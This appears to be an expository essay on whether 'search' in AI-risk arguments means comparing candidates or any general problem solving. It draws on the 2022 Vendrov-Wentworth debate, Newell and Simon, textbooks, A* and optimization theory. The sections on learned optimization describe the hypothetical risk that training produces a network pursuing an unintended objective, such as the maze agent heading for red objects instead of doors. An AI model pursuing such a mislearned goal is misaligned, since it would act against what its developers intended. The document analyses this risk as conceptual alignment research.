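# Search and optimization: should general problem solving count as search in arguments about AI risk?

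## The disagreement over the word "search"

In artificial intelligence, search means finding a good answer among many possible ones, such as a route across a map, a move in a chess game, or values for the internal numbers of a neural network. According to an influential argument about AI risk, training may produce a network that runs its own search, possibly for something its developers never intended. People who discuss this argument disagree about what would count as search inside a network. Some use the word for a procedure that generates possible answers, evaluates them and returns a good one, while others use it for any general method that takes in a problem and returns a solution, regardless of how it finds the solution.

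The two meanings came into conflict in August 2022 on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, linked websites where researchers discuss how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Ivan Vendrov (2022) argued that the usual way of training networks is unlikely to produce internal search, because search takes up computation and memory that a network could use for a better ready-made policy. Vendrov was disputing, among others, John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who expected trained systems to contain a search process with simple objectives. Wentworth asked exactly what Vendrov thought "search" meant. Vendrov answered that a program is more "search-like" the more it enumerates possible actions and evaluates their consequences.

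Wentworth replied that this was "definitely not what I mean by search". For Wentworth, a general search process takes a problem or objective from a broad class and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the objective. Enumerating actions is one very inefficient way to do that.

Vendrov's counterexample was Gauss-Jordan elimination, a procedure for solving systems of linear equations exactly. It accepts any such system and returns the solution, so it seems to fit Wentworth's description. But it computes the solution directly, without evaluating any possibilities, and Vendrov thought it "quite strange" to call it a search algorithm. Vendrov suspected that Wentworth was using "search" and "optimization" as synonyms, when search is only a part of optimization.

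Wentworth more or less accepted the diagnosis but denied that it mattered. He wrote that, insofar as any of this bears on the arguments about networks that optimize, "it's the notion of search/optimization as general problem solving which applies there". Another commenter objected that such a broad definition would include lookup tables (stored lists that pair each input with its answer) and every other way of solving a problem. Wentworth replied that it excludes methods specific to a small number of problems.

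Vendrov and Wentworth both counted gradient descent, the standard method for training networks, and A*, a classic route-finding algorithm, as search, but for different reasons. Vendrov counted them because they typically evaluate millions of candidates on realistic problems. Wentworth counted gradient descent because it works for a very broad class of objectives, and thought that hardly any of its algorithmic work consists of directly evaluating the consequences of actions.

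The two definitions classify human reasoning differently. Both writers thought that people solving hard problems look at few complete solutions and rely mostly on abstractions and analogies. Vendrov concluded that human reasoning is "not very search-like", while Wentworth took it as an example of more advanced search. So if training produced a network that reasoned like a skilled person, they could disagree about whether it was searching even if they agreed on all the facts about the network.

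Separate names help distinguish the two senses. *Candidate comparison*, the narrow sense, means generating several possible answers, evaluating them and returning a good one. Vendrov added a note to the post adopting this sense and linking it to "selection", a term from the alignment researcher Abram Demski. *General-purpose search* is Wentworth's term for the wide sense, from a follow-up essay of August 15, 2022.

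In that essay, *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), Wentworth reported that people discussing a proposed safety technique turned out to have "radically different pictures" of what search is. The essay repeated the wide definition almost word for word and drew the same objection. Oliver Sourbut, a commenter, pointed out that the definition seems to include matrix inversion for least-squares problems, the standard exact calculation for fitting a line to data, but allowed that the phrase "fairly broad range" of problems might be meant to exclude it. TurnTrout, another commenter, proposed saying "planning" instead, then withdrew the suggestion because "planning" has misleading associations of its own. Wentworth wanted to keep "search" because it is associated with algorithms like A*, which in Wentworth's view do not resemble the crude generate-and-discard procedure that many readers had in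 mind.

The disagreement was partly about what training does, and the two senses of "search" made it hard to see how large that part was. After reading the follow-up, Vendrov moved "substantially towards expecting" that training would produce inner algorithms resembling A*, which count as search even in the narrow sense. Vendrov changed position because of an argument about how systems could acquire widely useful heuristics, which are rules that guide toward good answers without guaranteeing them. Vendrov still rejected the older argument that training favors search because search is compact.

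### Training and the optimizers it may produce

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers choose a loss function, which measures how badly the network performs on training examples, and then run gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters automatically to reduce the loss. At each step, the algorithm calculates how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, then shifts all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers it. One step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the parameters, L is the loss and η is a small step size. Training repeats this step many times.

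Developers decide what a network should score well on, but not how it computes its answers. Two networks with equally low loss can run quite different algorithms. The risk argument is about one kind of algorithm that training might produce.

Its best-known statement comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which calls the training process the *base optimizer*. The base optimizer's search space, the set of possible answers it searches for a good one, consists of all the settings the parameters could take. Its *objective*, the criterion by which it scores those settings, is called the base objective. If training produces a network that itself runs an optimization process when someone uses it, the paper calls that network a *mesa-optimizer*, from a Greek word it translates as "below". A plainer name is "learned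 optimizer". A learned optimizer has its own search space, perhaps the moves open to it in a game, and its own objective, called the mesa-objective. The mesa-objective is whatever criterion happened to produce good performance during training, and no programmer writes it down.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" uses the term learned optimizer for the whole network, considered as a certain type of algorithm, and warns against picturing it as a small agent inside the network.

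### The 2019 definition of an optimizer

Everything then depends on what makes an algorithm an optimizer. For Hubinger and colleagues, a system is one if it is "internally searching through a search space" for elements that score high on an objective function, and if that function is "explicitly represented within the system". The definition has three parts:

- an internal process of searching;
- a search space, made up of possible outputs, policies, plans, strategies or something similar;
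- an objective that the system itself explicitly represents.

Gradient descent meets all three conditions, with parameter settings as its search space, and so does a planning program that examines possible plans and picks one that does well. "Risks from Learned Optimization" also gives the example of TreeQN, a game-playing network whose designers built a tree search into it. The network predicts where different sequences of actions would lead as part of estimating how good each action is. The worry is that training could produce a similar search without anyone designing it.

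The definition concerns what goes on inside a system, not what the system achieves. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which reliably keeps water in a bottle but runs no optimization algorithm. The optimizer was the person who designed the cap by searching through possible tools for one that would hold water in. They say the same of ordinary image classifiers, which training optimizes for low error but which generally do not optimize anything themselves.

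Behavior is much easier to observe than the process that produces it, but a definition of search based on behavior alone would include everything. For any object, one can write down an objective that equals 1 if the object does what it in fact does and 0 otherwise. A brick maximizes that objective perfectly. Knowing this doesn't help predict what the brick will do in a new situation, whereas knowing the criterion a planner uses to rank its plans may help a good deal.

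"Risks from Learned Optimization" also draws a looser comparison with evolution. Natural selection shaped both plants and people, roughly speaking, for reproductive fitness. Most organisms, including plants, only follow heuristics that evolution selected in advance. According to the paper, human brains also run goal-directed optimization algorithms, which is why people can do things that are new to evolution, such as building computers, or that don't help reproductive fitness, such as deciding not to have children. The paper presents this as an "evocative analogy" that probably won't hold up under close scrutiny.

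Of the definition's three parts, the internal process of searching is the one Vendrov and Wentworth would explain differently. The definition doesn't say what "searching" means. *Searching for Search*, a post from November 2022, starts from this same definition and credits it with making some concrete algorithms unambiguously qualify as search. But the post concedes that, once one tries to describe the general class, "we don't even know what 'search' is".

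### One word in three steps

Stripped down, the risk argument runs as follows:

1. Training favors networks that search internally.
2. A network that searches internally has an objective.
3. That objective may differ from the one its developers wanted.

The usual reason for the claim about training is that a search procedure can be a compact substitute for a long list of memorized responses. A toy example from Hubinger and colleagues shows how the resulting objective could be wrong. Developers train an agent to navigate mazes, rewarding it with 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. In every training maze, the doors happen to be red. An agent whose objective is "reach something red" earns the same reward as one whose objective is "reach a door", so developers can't tell them apart from the training results. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may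 still navigate competently but head for a red object instead of a door.

The claim between these two is that a model that does search has an objective. Hubinger defended it on AXRP (2021), a podcast about research on existential risk from AI, and called the paper's definition of optimization "very mechanistic". In Hubinger's account, a model that does search selects from a large space of things by some criterion, and "that criterion has become an objective of sorts" because it shapes what the model outputs.

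The argument holds only if "search" means the same thing each time it appears. Suppose someone argues that training favors general-purpose search, since a system facing varied problems does well to have a general way of solving them, and then borrows Hubinger's reason for thinking that the resulting network has an objective. That reason, as Hubinger put it, is about looking over many things and selecting some of them, which is candidate comparison. It would not apply to a network that solved problems the way Gauss-Jordan elimination does, without selecting anything. Both premises could therefore be true, each in its own sense of "search", and the conclusion would still not follow.

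One can repair the argument by using either sense of "search" consistently, but each choice leaves a claim that needs defending. If "search" always means comparing candidates, Hubinger's reason applies directly, but the claim about training must answer Vendrov's objection that comparing candidates takes a lot of computation. Vendrov limited that objection to inner search, so training might still produce other forms of inner optimization, such as control, which is the steering by feedback that a thermostat does. If "search" always means general-purpose search, the objection is much weaker, since a general solver need not try many candidates. But the link to an objective then needs a different defense. One possible defense is that a general solver has to receive a goal before it can return a plan, so a network that uses one must get a goal from somewhere. It then matters where the goal comes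 from and whether it stays the same across situations, and the wide definition doesn't specify either.

In a footnote to their 2019 paper, Hubinger and colleagues say that their real worry is optimization toward a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that search gives a system enough structure that one can expect it to have coherent objectives, but they admit that it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for this.

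The 2019 paper's definition describes searching *through* a space for high-scoring elements, which fits candidate comparison more naturally than the wider sense of "search". So does Hubinger's explanation on AXRP. Wentworth read the paper's argument in the wider sense, and Vendrov did too, to some extent, remarking in another comment that Hubinger seemed to be using a broader definition than the post's, one closer to Wentworth's. That remark is only indirect evidence about the 2019 paper, because it concerned a different piece by Hubinger, on whether the smallest circuit that performs a task could be deceptive. Wentworth also preferred the wider sense because, if he understood correctly, the field of AI has historically used the word that way.

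## How artificial intelligence research has used "search"

Wentworth made the claim about history in passing, hedged it, and cited no texts. The best evidence for it comes from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs in the 1950s. They recalled in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1975) that for roughly the field's first ten years, studying how to solve problems and studying search were "almost synonymous".

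That sentence describes how researchers spent their time, but it doesn't show what they meant by "search". The rest of the text is more useful for that, because much of it is about what search is and how knowledge changes it. The text is the lecture Newell and Simon gave on receiving the Turing Award, computer science's best-known prize.

### Generate and test

The lecture's main claim about search is the *heuristic search hypothesis*, which says that a "physical symbol system" solves problems by search, meaning "by generating and progressively modifying symbol structures until it produces a solution structure". Newell and Simon used the term "physical symbol system" for a machine that stores expressions made of symbols and runs processes that turn them into other expressions. General-purpose computers closely resemble these systems, and Newell and Simon considered human beings to be examples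 of them.

This rests on an account of problems in which stating a problem means specifying a test that recognizes solutions and a generator that produces potential solutions. Solving the problem means using the generator to produce something that passes the test. With a combination lock, the test is whether the lock opens, and a simple generator would dial 000, 001, 002 and so on. Researchers call this scheme *generate and test*.

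Newell and Simon add that we have a problem only if our generator doesn't produce a solution immediately. In chess, it is easy to generate legal moves and to test for checkmate, but nobody had a generator of winning moves. So players and programs generate alternatives and evaluate them with approximate measures, which are often wrong. When time is limited, a system does better the earlier it generates real solutions, and Newell and Simon identify intelligence with how well it does this. They note that no system can do better than chance if the solutions are scattered at random among the possibilities.

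Newell and Simon present the hypothesis that symbol systems solve problems by search as an empirical law, comparable to the doctrine that all living things consist of cells. This is awkward for Wentworth, because if "search" just meant solving problems, the law would be that symbol systems solve problems by solving problems, which needs no evidence. But Newell and Simon's account of a problem already includes a generator and a test, which nearly guarantees that solving one involves search. They noticed this and asked whether it "could be otherwise".

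### An equation solver that makes no wrong guesses

Newell and Simon's first worked example is solving the equation AX + B = CX + D, which most people do without comparing anything, even though the hypothesis sounds like it describes comparing candidates.

One could solve it by guessing numbers and substituting them into the equation. Newell and Simon say they would not call such a generator intelligent. A better one modifies the equation itself. Take 5X + 2 = 3X + 10:

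1. There is an unwanted 3X on the right. Subtract it from both sides: 2X + 2 = 10.
2. There is an unwanted 2 on the left. Subtract it from both sides: 2X = 8.
3. There is an unwanted coefficient of 2. Divide both sides by it: X = 4.

The designer of this procedure built in a rule, valid for all equations of this type, that every change must leave the equation's solution the same. At each step, the procedure compares the current equation with the target form, "X = some number", and picks a change that removes one of the differences. Newell and Simon call this technique *means-ends analysis*. It was central to their General Problem Solver, a program from about 1957 that *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (1958) describes. They meant the program to work on many kinds of problem, and it combined means-ends analysis with a form of depth-first search, which follows one line of steps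 as far as it can before backing up to try another.

Newell and Simon count the equation solver as search, though they concede that it may seem "an unusual, even pathological, example of search". They write that it isn't trial and error, "for though there were a few trials, there was no error". They picture a search as a tree in which each expression leads to B new ones, giving about B^D branches after D steps. If B is 30, four steps give 810,000 branches. In the equation solver B is 1, so the tree is a single line however long the calculation. Linear programming, which finds the best value of a linear quantity under linear constraints, may also take a lot of computation, they write, "but the search does not branch".

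Gauss-Jordan elimination, Vendrov's counterexample, does to several equations at once roughly what the three steps above do to one. It makes only changes that preserve the solution, in an order that brings the system closer to a form where each unknown stands alone. Newell and Simon don't discuss it, but it is hard to see how they could call the one-equation procedure search and not the larger version. The usage may be as strange as Vendrov thought, but Newell and Simon, two founders of the field, used the word in much the same way in their Turing lecture.

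Newell and Simon count the equation solver as search because it produces a series of expressions, each a modification of the last, until one passes the test. Their reason, unlike Wentworth's, does not depend on generality, since the procedure solves only one narrow type of problem. Wentworth's definition leaves out such narrow methods, so it arguably excludes Newell and Simon's example.

Newell and Simon observe that the better generator "incorporates some of the tests the solution must satisfy", so it never produces expressions that would fail those tests. If a designer built in enough of the tests, the criterion for a good answer would be implicit in the system's steps rather than a separate part of it. This complicates the risk argument, because such a procedure could still be search in Newell and Simon's broad sense without meeting the 2019 definition of an optimizer, which requires an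 explicitly represented objective.

### Knowledge in place of search

Newell and Simon are not entirely consistent about this. Elsewhere in the lecture, they say that a system searches when its knowledge runs out. A system that knows enough "simply proceeds directly towards its goal", and it faces large amounts of search only in unfamiliar territory. One part of the lecture is headed "Intelligence Without Much Search".

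Their main evidence there is chess. Chess programs of the time grew trees that could reach a million branches or more, while the strongest human players seldom explored more than a hundred. Newell and Simon attribute much of the difference to memory. A master recognizes something like 50,000 patterns on the board and uses them to think of moves. They call this "substituting recognition for search", which is close to Vendrov's view that human reasoning is not very search-like, although a grandmaster who looks at a hundred branches is still searching.

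Newell and Simon also discuss a puzzle about a checkerboard with two diagonally opposite corners cut off, leaving 62 squares. The task is to determine whether 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, can cover the board exactly. A system could try every arrangement, or it could notice that the missing corners have the same color. This makes the task impossible, because 32 squares of one color and 30 of the other remain, while every domino covers one of each. Newell and Simon would rate a system highly for finding this argument, but they wonder whether it has escaped search or only moved the search from possible coverings to possible ways of representing the problem.

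Newell and Simon's lecture uses "search" broadly, for the whole activity of working toward a solution, and more narrowly, for the branching part that knowledge can remove. They conclude that search is fundamental to intelligent problem solving but that the amount of search doesn't measure the intelligence involved, which they call a somewhat paradoxical-sounding conclusion.

Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, had kept closer to the narrower use. His 1960 survey, *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, divided the work of making computers solve really difficult problems into five areas: search, pattern recognition, learning, planning and induction. He treated search as a fallback, something to program "when we do not know exactly how to solve a certain problem". Anyone who can check a proposed answer can in principle solve a problem by checking every possible answer, but Minsky estimated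 that a full search would involve about 10^40 move choices in checkers and about 10^120 in chess.

Minsky called the alternative to search complete analysis. Without it, "there must always remain some core of search, or 'trial and error'". Mathematicians have a complete analysis of linear equations, so on this view Gauss-Jordan elimination would have no core of search. This is probably the best early support for Vendrov's position.

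Minsky's notion of search still covered more than listing and checking answers. It included *hill-climbing*, a close relative of gradient descent. In hill-climbing, a machine tries small changes to its inputs, moves in the direction that raises the output most steeply, and repeats until the output stops improving.

### Two textbook definitions

Students of AI now mostly meet the word in textbooks, and two of the best-known ones explain it differently.

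Russell and Norvig (2010), in *Solving Problems by Searching*, give what looks like Wentworth's definition. They write that a search algorithm "takes a problem as input and returns a solution", where the solution is a sequence of actions. The definition doesn't specify how the algorithm finds the solution, which makes it a strong precedent for Wentworth's.

But the sentence just before it defines search as "looking for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal". Russell and Norvig also use "problem" as a technical term. A problem consists of an initial state, the available actions, a model of what each action does, a test for whether a state is a goal, and a cost for each path. A search algorithm in their sense has to accept a description of this kind. Solving linear equations could be described this way, with systems of equations as the states, the permitted manipulations as the actions,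 and a system with each unknown alone as the goal. A search algorithm could then work on that description. Gauss-Jordan elimination takes a grid of coefficients instead, and its designers settled the actions and the goal in advance.

Russell and Norvig also contrast search with special-purpose methods, using the problem of placing eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. They say that efficient special-purpose algorithms exist for this problem, but that it remains a useful test for search algorithms. A naive formulation gives about 1.8 × 10^14 sequences of placements to investigate. The contrast fits Wentworth's exclusion of narrow methods. It fits Vendrov's position equally well, because the special-purpose algorithms avoid investigating those sequences.

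Other teaching materials also pair a description of search as a process with an input-output definition of a search algorithm. A slide from MIT's *6.034 Artificial Intelligence* (2004) defines search as the "process of looking for a solution" and, directly below, a search algorithm as one that takes a problem and returns a solution. Online notes that follow newer wording of *Solving Problems by Searching* put more emphasis on the process, in which the agent simulates sequences of actions in a model of the world until it finds one that reaches the goal. These notes call the input a "search problem" rather than just a problem, which makes the input-output definition a little circular as an account of what search is.

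Poole and Mackworth (2017) explain in *Searching for Solutions* that an agent usually has only a description that lets it recognize a solution, "not an algorithm to solve ...", and therefore has to search. Poole, Mackworth and Goebel (1998) gave almost the same explanation in their lecture slides, *Searching*. Taken literally, this explanation excludes Gauss-Jordan elimination, since anyone who has that procedure already has an algorithm for solving linear equations and doesn't need to search.

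This can't be taken completely literally, however, because Poole and Mackworth's own first example of a search problem is finding the best route on a map, and there are good algorithms for that, such as A*. They presumably mean an algorithm that leads to the answer without exploring, and their description of the process in an earlier edition confirms this. In *Problem Solving as Search*, search proceeds by repeatedly picking a partial solution, stopping if it reaches the goal, and otherwise extending it "by one more arc in all possible ways". Gauss-Jordan elimination doesn't fit this description because it extends its work in only one way.

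### A* on a small map

Since Vendrov and Wentworth both used A* as an example of search, it helps to see what the algorithm does. Suppose we want the shortest route from S to G on a map with two towns between them, A and B, and these roads:

- S to A, length 1
- S to B, length 4
- A to B, length 2
- A to G, length 6
- B to G, length 2

A* also needs an estimate of the remaining distance from each place to G. In this example, the estimates are 4 from S, 3 from A, 2 from B and 0 from G. On a real map, they could be straight-line distances.

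The algorithm keeps a collection of routes that start at S, called the *frontier*. In Poole and Mackworth's general version, *A Generic Searching Algorithm*, each step takes one route off the frontier, checks whether it ends at the goal, and if not puts back every route that extends it by one road. A* always takes the route with the lowest score f = g + h, where g is the length of the route so far and h is the estimated distance remaining. Leaving out routes that return to a town already visited, it runs like this:

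| Step | Route taken off | Routes added | Frontier afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S, score 0 + 4 = 4 | S-A, 1 + 3 = 4; S-B, 4 + 2 = 6 | S-A (4), S-B (6) |
| 2 | S-A, score 4 | S-A-B, 3 + 2 = 5; S-A-G, 7 + 0 = 7 | S-A-B (5), S-B (6), S-A-G (7) |
| 3 | S-A-B, score 5 | S-A-B-G, 5 + 0 = 5 | S-A-B-G (5), S-B (6), S-A-G (7) |
| 4 | S-A-B-G, score 5 | none, because it ends at G | |

The answer is S-A-B-G, with length 5. The algorithm found a complete route, S-A-G, in step 2, but it kept searching because that route had length 7 and partial routes on the frontier might turn out shorter.

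Four complete routes on this map visit no town twice, and A* built only two of them. It never built S-B-G (length 6) or S-B-A-G (length 12), because it didn't need to extend S-B. None of the estimates is longer than the true remaining distance, so every route that begins with S-B is at least as long as its score of 6, and the route of length 5 is shorter. Russell and Norvig call this *pruning*, or "eliminating possibilities from consideration without having to examine them". With poorer estimates, the algorithm has to do more work. If they were all 0, S-B would have a score of only 4, and A* would have to extend it before accepting the route of length 5.

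Russell and Norvig describe a system for Microsoft's online maps that combined a two-way version of A* with stored routes between landmarks. It could find an optimal path on a 24-million-point graph of the United States while searching less than 0.1% of the graph. But they warn that for most problems the number of states A* must examine still grows exponentially with the length of the solution.

Wentworth is therefore right that A* does not work by listing complete answers and scoring each one. It ranks partial routes, each standing for all the complete routes that start that way. Partial answers should surely count as candidates, and A* then fits candidate comparison well, since at step 3 it chose by score among the three routes on the frontier. If only complete answers counted, even Vendrov's own central example would fit rather badly. The equation solver has no counterpart to S-B, an alternative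 that A* generated and scored but did not pursue.

### Weak and strong methods

Newell and Simon call general techniques of this sort *weak methods*. Their examples include means-ends analysis and best-first search, the family to which A* belongs. A weak method needs little knowledge of the particular problem, so it applies very widely, but it only controls the explosive growth of the search tree and doesn't prevent it. People use weak methods when there isn't enough knowledge, or enough structure in the problem, for "search to be avoided entirely".

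A *strong method* relies on special facts about one kind of problem, so it can be very powerful for those problems and useless for others. Newell and Simon illustrate the difference by comparing linear programming with the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a set of cities. The theory of linear programming is good enough that every step leads toward the solution. But they thought the traveling salesman problem and others like it could seldom be solved without a branching search.

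Wentworth's distinction between general methods and methods specific to a few problems is very close to this one, so it has a respectable history. AI researchers built general problem-solving programs out of weak methods, and they called what those programs did search. In *A Universal Weak Method*, Laird and Newell suggested that weak methods may be the basic methods of all intelligent systems. They proposed a single scheme for organizing knowledge that would produce "the appropriate search behavior" for whatever knowledge of the task was available. Newell's broadest claim, from 1980, is quoted in the University of Auckland's lecture slides *Blind Search* (2008): "The fundamental organisational unit of all human symbolic activity is the problem space." A problem space is roughly a set of states and the operators for moving between them. But Newell distinguished searching such a space from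 retrieving knowledge.

But weak methods are also the ones that try alternatives, because a method that assumes little about a problem has little to guide it. In the programs Newell and Simon described, general methods therefore usually compared alternatives, and the procedures that went straight to the answer were usually narrow. This may be why the field used one word, "search", for both generality and comparison. Vendrov and Wentworth disagreed about a solver that is very general but compares few candidates. Such solvers were rare among the programs of the time, although Newell and Simon saw something like them in people.

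### How far the history supports each side

Wentworth's historical claim is about half right. AI researchers used "search" for more than brute-force enumeration of actions and their consequences. The term also covered hill-climbing, means-ends analysis and A*, and Newell and Simon stretched it to include a calculation with no alternatives.

This doesn't show that "search" meant general problem solving by any method. The input-output definition of a search *algorithm* comes closest, but Russell and Norvig's chapter and the MIT slide both also describe search as looking for a solution. Minsky made search one of five parts of problem solving. Poole and Mackworth introduce it for cases where no direct procedure is available. Even Newell and Simon, who used the word most freely, meant a particular process in which a system generates structures and modifies them until one passes a test.

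Vendrov's narrow sense is closer to the typical case, provided that partial answers count as candidates. It is stricter than the founders were, as Gauss-Jordan elimination shows. Newell and Simon's reasoning would count the method as a search with one branch, but Minsky's and Poole and Mackworth's would not count it as search. AI researchers never had much reason to settle the point, because linear equations were not among the problems they found hard. Numerical mathematicians, who did work on such equations, made their own distinction between methods that compute an answer directly and methods that approach it by successive trials.

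## How optimization theory separates direct solution from search

An optimization problem has two parts. The *objective* is a function that assigns a number to each possible answer, and the *feasible set* is the collection of answers the problem allows. Solving the problem means finding an allowed answer with the lowest number, or the highest if the aim is to maximize. The definition doesn't specify a method for finding that answer, so "optimization" in this field refers to a kind of problem, and whether solving it takes any search depends on the method used. Vendrov suspected Wentworth of treating "search" and "optimization" as synonyms, but they have different meanings in optimization theory.

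A small example is enough to show most of the methods. The task is to minimize

f(x, y) = x² + xy + 1.5y² − 3x − 5y

over all pairs of real numbers. The graph of f is a bowl, and its lowest point is at x = 0.8, y = 1.4, where f is −4.7.

### Computing the answer

At the bottom of a smooth bowl the surface is flat, so both slopes are zero there. The slope of f in the x direction is 2x + y − 3, and in the y direction it is x + 3y − 5. Setting both to zero gives two linear equations:

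- 2x + y = 3
- x + 3y = 5

This bowl curves upward in every direction, so the one flat point must be the minimum.

Gauss-Jordan elimination solves such a system by writing its coefficients in rows and changing the rows in ways that preserve the solution. Willison (2002), in *Gauss Jordan Elimination*, describes the procedure as a loop over the columns. For each column, the procedure finds a row with a nonzero entry there, divides that row so that the entry becomes 1, then subtracts multiples of the row from the others until the rest of the column is 0. In the table below, each row lists the coefficient of x, the coefficient of y and the right-hand side.

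| Operation | Row 1 | Row 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2, 1, 3 | 1, 3, 5 |
| Divide row 1 by 2 | 1, 0.5, 1.5 | 1, 3, 5 |
| Subtract row 1 from row 2 | 1, 0.5, 1.5 | 0, 2.5, 3.5 |
| Divide row 2 by 2.5 | 1, 0.5, 1.5 | 0, 1, 1.4 |
| Subtract 0.5 × row 2 from row 1 | 1, 0, 0.8 | 0, 1, 1.4 |

The final rows give x = 0.8 and y = 1.4. The procedure never evaluates f, and the amount of work is predictable, growing roughly as the cube of the number of unknowns. Numerical analysts call this a *direct method*, meaning that it computes an exact answer (apart from rounding) in a fixed number of steps without trying possible answers.

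Most optimization problems can't be solved directly. Chewi (2026), in *Lectures on Optimization*, gives the example of logistic regression, a standard way to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Finding the best-fitting parameters is a bowl-shaped problem much like this one, but no formula gives them, so statisticians have to approximate them.

### Trying points

The crudest alternative is to evaluate f at many points and keep the best. If x and y each run from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.2, there are 11 × 11 = 121 points to evaluate. The lowest value among them is −4.7, at (0.8, 1.4). This is the exact answer only because it happens to lie on the grid. With steps of 0.25, the best grid point would be (0.75, 1.5), where f is −4.6875. Someone also had to guess that the answer lay between 0 and 2. The number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of variables, so ten variables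 with eleven values each would take about 26 billion evaluations.

Gradient descent needs far fewer points because it uses the slopes. At (0, 0) the slopes are −3 and −5, so with a step size of 0.4 it moves to (1.2, 2). There the slopes are 1.4 and 2.2, so the next point is (0.64, 1.12). The points alternately overshoot and undershoot the answer, and each step multiplies the distance to it by about 0.447. Eighteen steps reduce the error a millionfold, but in exact arithmetic, gradient descent from this starting point never reaches the answer.

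The figure of 0.447 depends on the shape of the bowl. Chewi's notes show that the best fixed step size is 2/(α + β), where α and β are the smallest and largest curvatures. This step size guarantees a factor of (κ − 1)/(κ + 1), where κ = β/α. Here α is about 1.38 and β about 3.62, so κ is about 2.62. In a narrow valley with κ = 100, the guaranteed factor would be 0.98, and a millionfold reduction could take about 690 steps.

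Gradient descent is an *iterative method*, which means it produces a sequence of trial answers, each ideally better than the last, until someone decides the answer is good enough. It may not count as comparing candidates, because it moves from one point to the next without rejecting any others.

### Where the field says "search"

Several iterative techniques have "search" in their names. The clearest example is *direct search*, which, despite its name, is close to the opposite of a direct method. Robert Hooke and T. A. Jeeves coined the phrase in 1961. Their definition, quoted in *Direct search methods* (Lewis, Torczon and Trosset, 2000), matches candidate comparison almost word for word. They describe "sequential examination of trial solutions", which involves comparing each trial to the best one so far and using a strategy based on earlier results to choose the next.

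One of the simplest direct searches goes back to the physicists Enrico Fermi and Nicholas Metropolis, who used an early computer at Los Alamos to fit theoretical parameters to experimental data. They changed one parameter at a time by a fixed step and kept changes that improved the fit. When no single change helped, they halved the step. In the worked example, the search starts at (0, 0) with a step of 1. It moves to (1, 0), where f is −2, and then to (1, 1), where f is −4.5. All four neighbors of (1, 1) are worse, so it halves the step and reaches (1, 1.5), where f is −4.625. After another halving, it reaches (0.75, 1.5), the best point on the coarser grid above.

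The Fermi-Metropolis procedure decides each move by checking whether a new point is better than the current one. Lewis and colleagues treat this as the defining feature of direct search, which needs only the ranking of the points and not their numerical values. If we replaced f with e^f, which ranks all points the same way, the procedure would make the same moves, but gradient descent would not, because the slopes would change.

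Lewis and colleagues don't count every method that uses only values of the objective f as direct search. For example, a method can estimate the slopes of f by evaluating it at nearby points and then take a gradient step. They exclude this method because it builds an approximation of f instead of just comparing the values of candidates.

*Line search* is a more limited operation. *Introduction to Line Search Methods* (Gleich, 2026) describes a family of algorithms that repeatedly choose a direction p and a step length α, then move from x to x + αp. The line search is the choice of α. A simple version works by trial and error, starting with α = 1 and halving it until f falls below its starting value. From (0, 0), where f is 0, in the direction (3, 5), α = 1 raises f to 27.5, but α = 0.5 lowers it to −1.625. Along this line, f equals 61.5α² − 34α, a parabola whose lowest point is at α = 34/123,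 or about 0.276. On a quadratic, therefore, a formula can give the best step without any trials, and people call this a line search too ("exact line search").

Iterative methods can also contain direct ones. Newton's method, which uses curvature as well as slope, finds the direction of each step by solving a linear system. Some of the software covered in the NEOS Guide's *Line Search Methods* solves this system by factoring a matrix, a method closely related to elimination, and then runs a line search along that direction.

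*Local search* usually refers to methods for problems with discrete answers, such as the traveling salesman problem. For that problem, a local search starts with a complete tour, tries small changes such as reversing one stretch, and keeps those that shorten the tour. Direct search uses the same idea with a different set of neighbors.

### Counting queries to a black box

In optimization theory's *black-box model*, a method can optimize a function f only by trying points. Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues (2026) credit the model to Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin in *How to Look Inside the Black Box*. The method has no access to the formula for f, so it submits points to an *oracle*, which returns the value of f at each point, or the value and the slopes. Theorists measure a method's efficiency by the number of queries it needs to reach a given accuracy on the worst problem in some class.

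The class of functions is essential because, as Chewi points out, for any single function there is an algorithm that simply outputs the right answer. For the worked example, this algorithm is a program that prints (0.8, 1.4) and makes no queries. Chewi calls such an algorithm silly, because it fails on every function with a different minimum, and so requires an algorithm to succeed on every function in the class. Wentworth's requirement that a search process handle a broad class of problems therefore has a counterpart in optimization theory, but there it applies to any algorithm worth measuring. The requirement doesn't distinguish search from direct solution, since Gauss-Jordan elimination also handles a whole class.

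How many queries a method needs depends on what is known about f. Suppose we know only that f is defined on a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and that f changes by at most L times the largest change in any coordinate. According to a theorem in Chewi's notes, any deterministic method that uses only values of f then needs at least ⌊L/2ε⌋^d queries to guarantee an error of at most ε, where the brackets mean rounding down. If L/2ε is 10, that is 100 queries in two dimensions and 10 billion in ten. For this class of functions, no such method can avoid the exponential growth in queries that makes grid search impractical. Methods can need far fewer queries if f is also convex (roughly, bowl-shaped), because the slopes at one point then limit where the minimum can be.

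Knowing the formula can help even more. Gasnikov and colleagues describe how *interior-point methods* generally beat, in theory and in practice, methods for convex problems that were provably the best possible in the black-box model. This is possible because interior-point methods use the internal structure of the problem, so the lower bounds for black-box methods don't apply to them. Gauss-Jordan elimination is an extreme case, since it works from the coefficients and makes no queries to f.

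The query count looks like a measure of how much searching a method does, but it is not quite one. Suppose a method can ask for slopes and knows that f is a quadratic in two variables. It queries three points:

- at (0, 0) the slopes are −3 and −5;
- at (1, 0) they are −1 and −4;
- at (0, 1) they are −2 and −2.

Moving from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes the slopes by 2 and 1, and moving from (0, 0) to (0, 1) changes them by 1 and 3. Those changes are the coefficients of the linear system, which elimination can then solve. The method has queried three points without choosing any of them as a possible answer, and it has compared no candidates.

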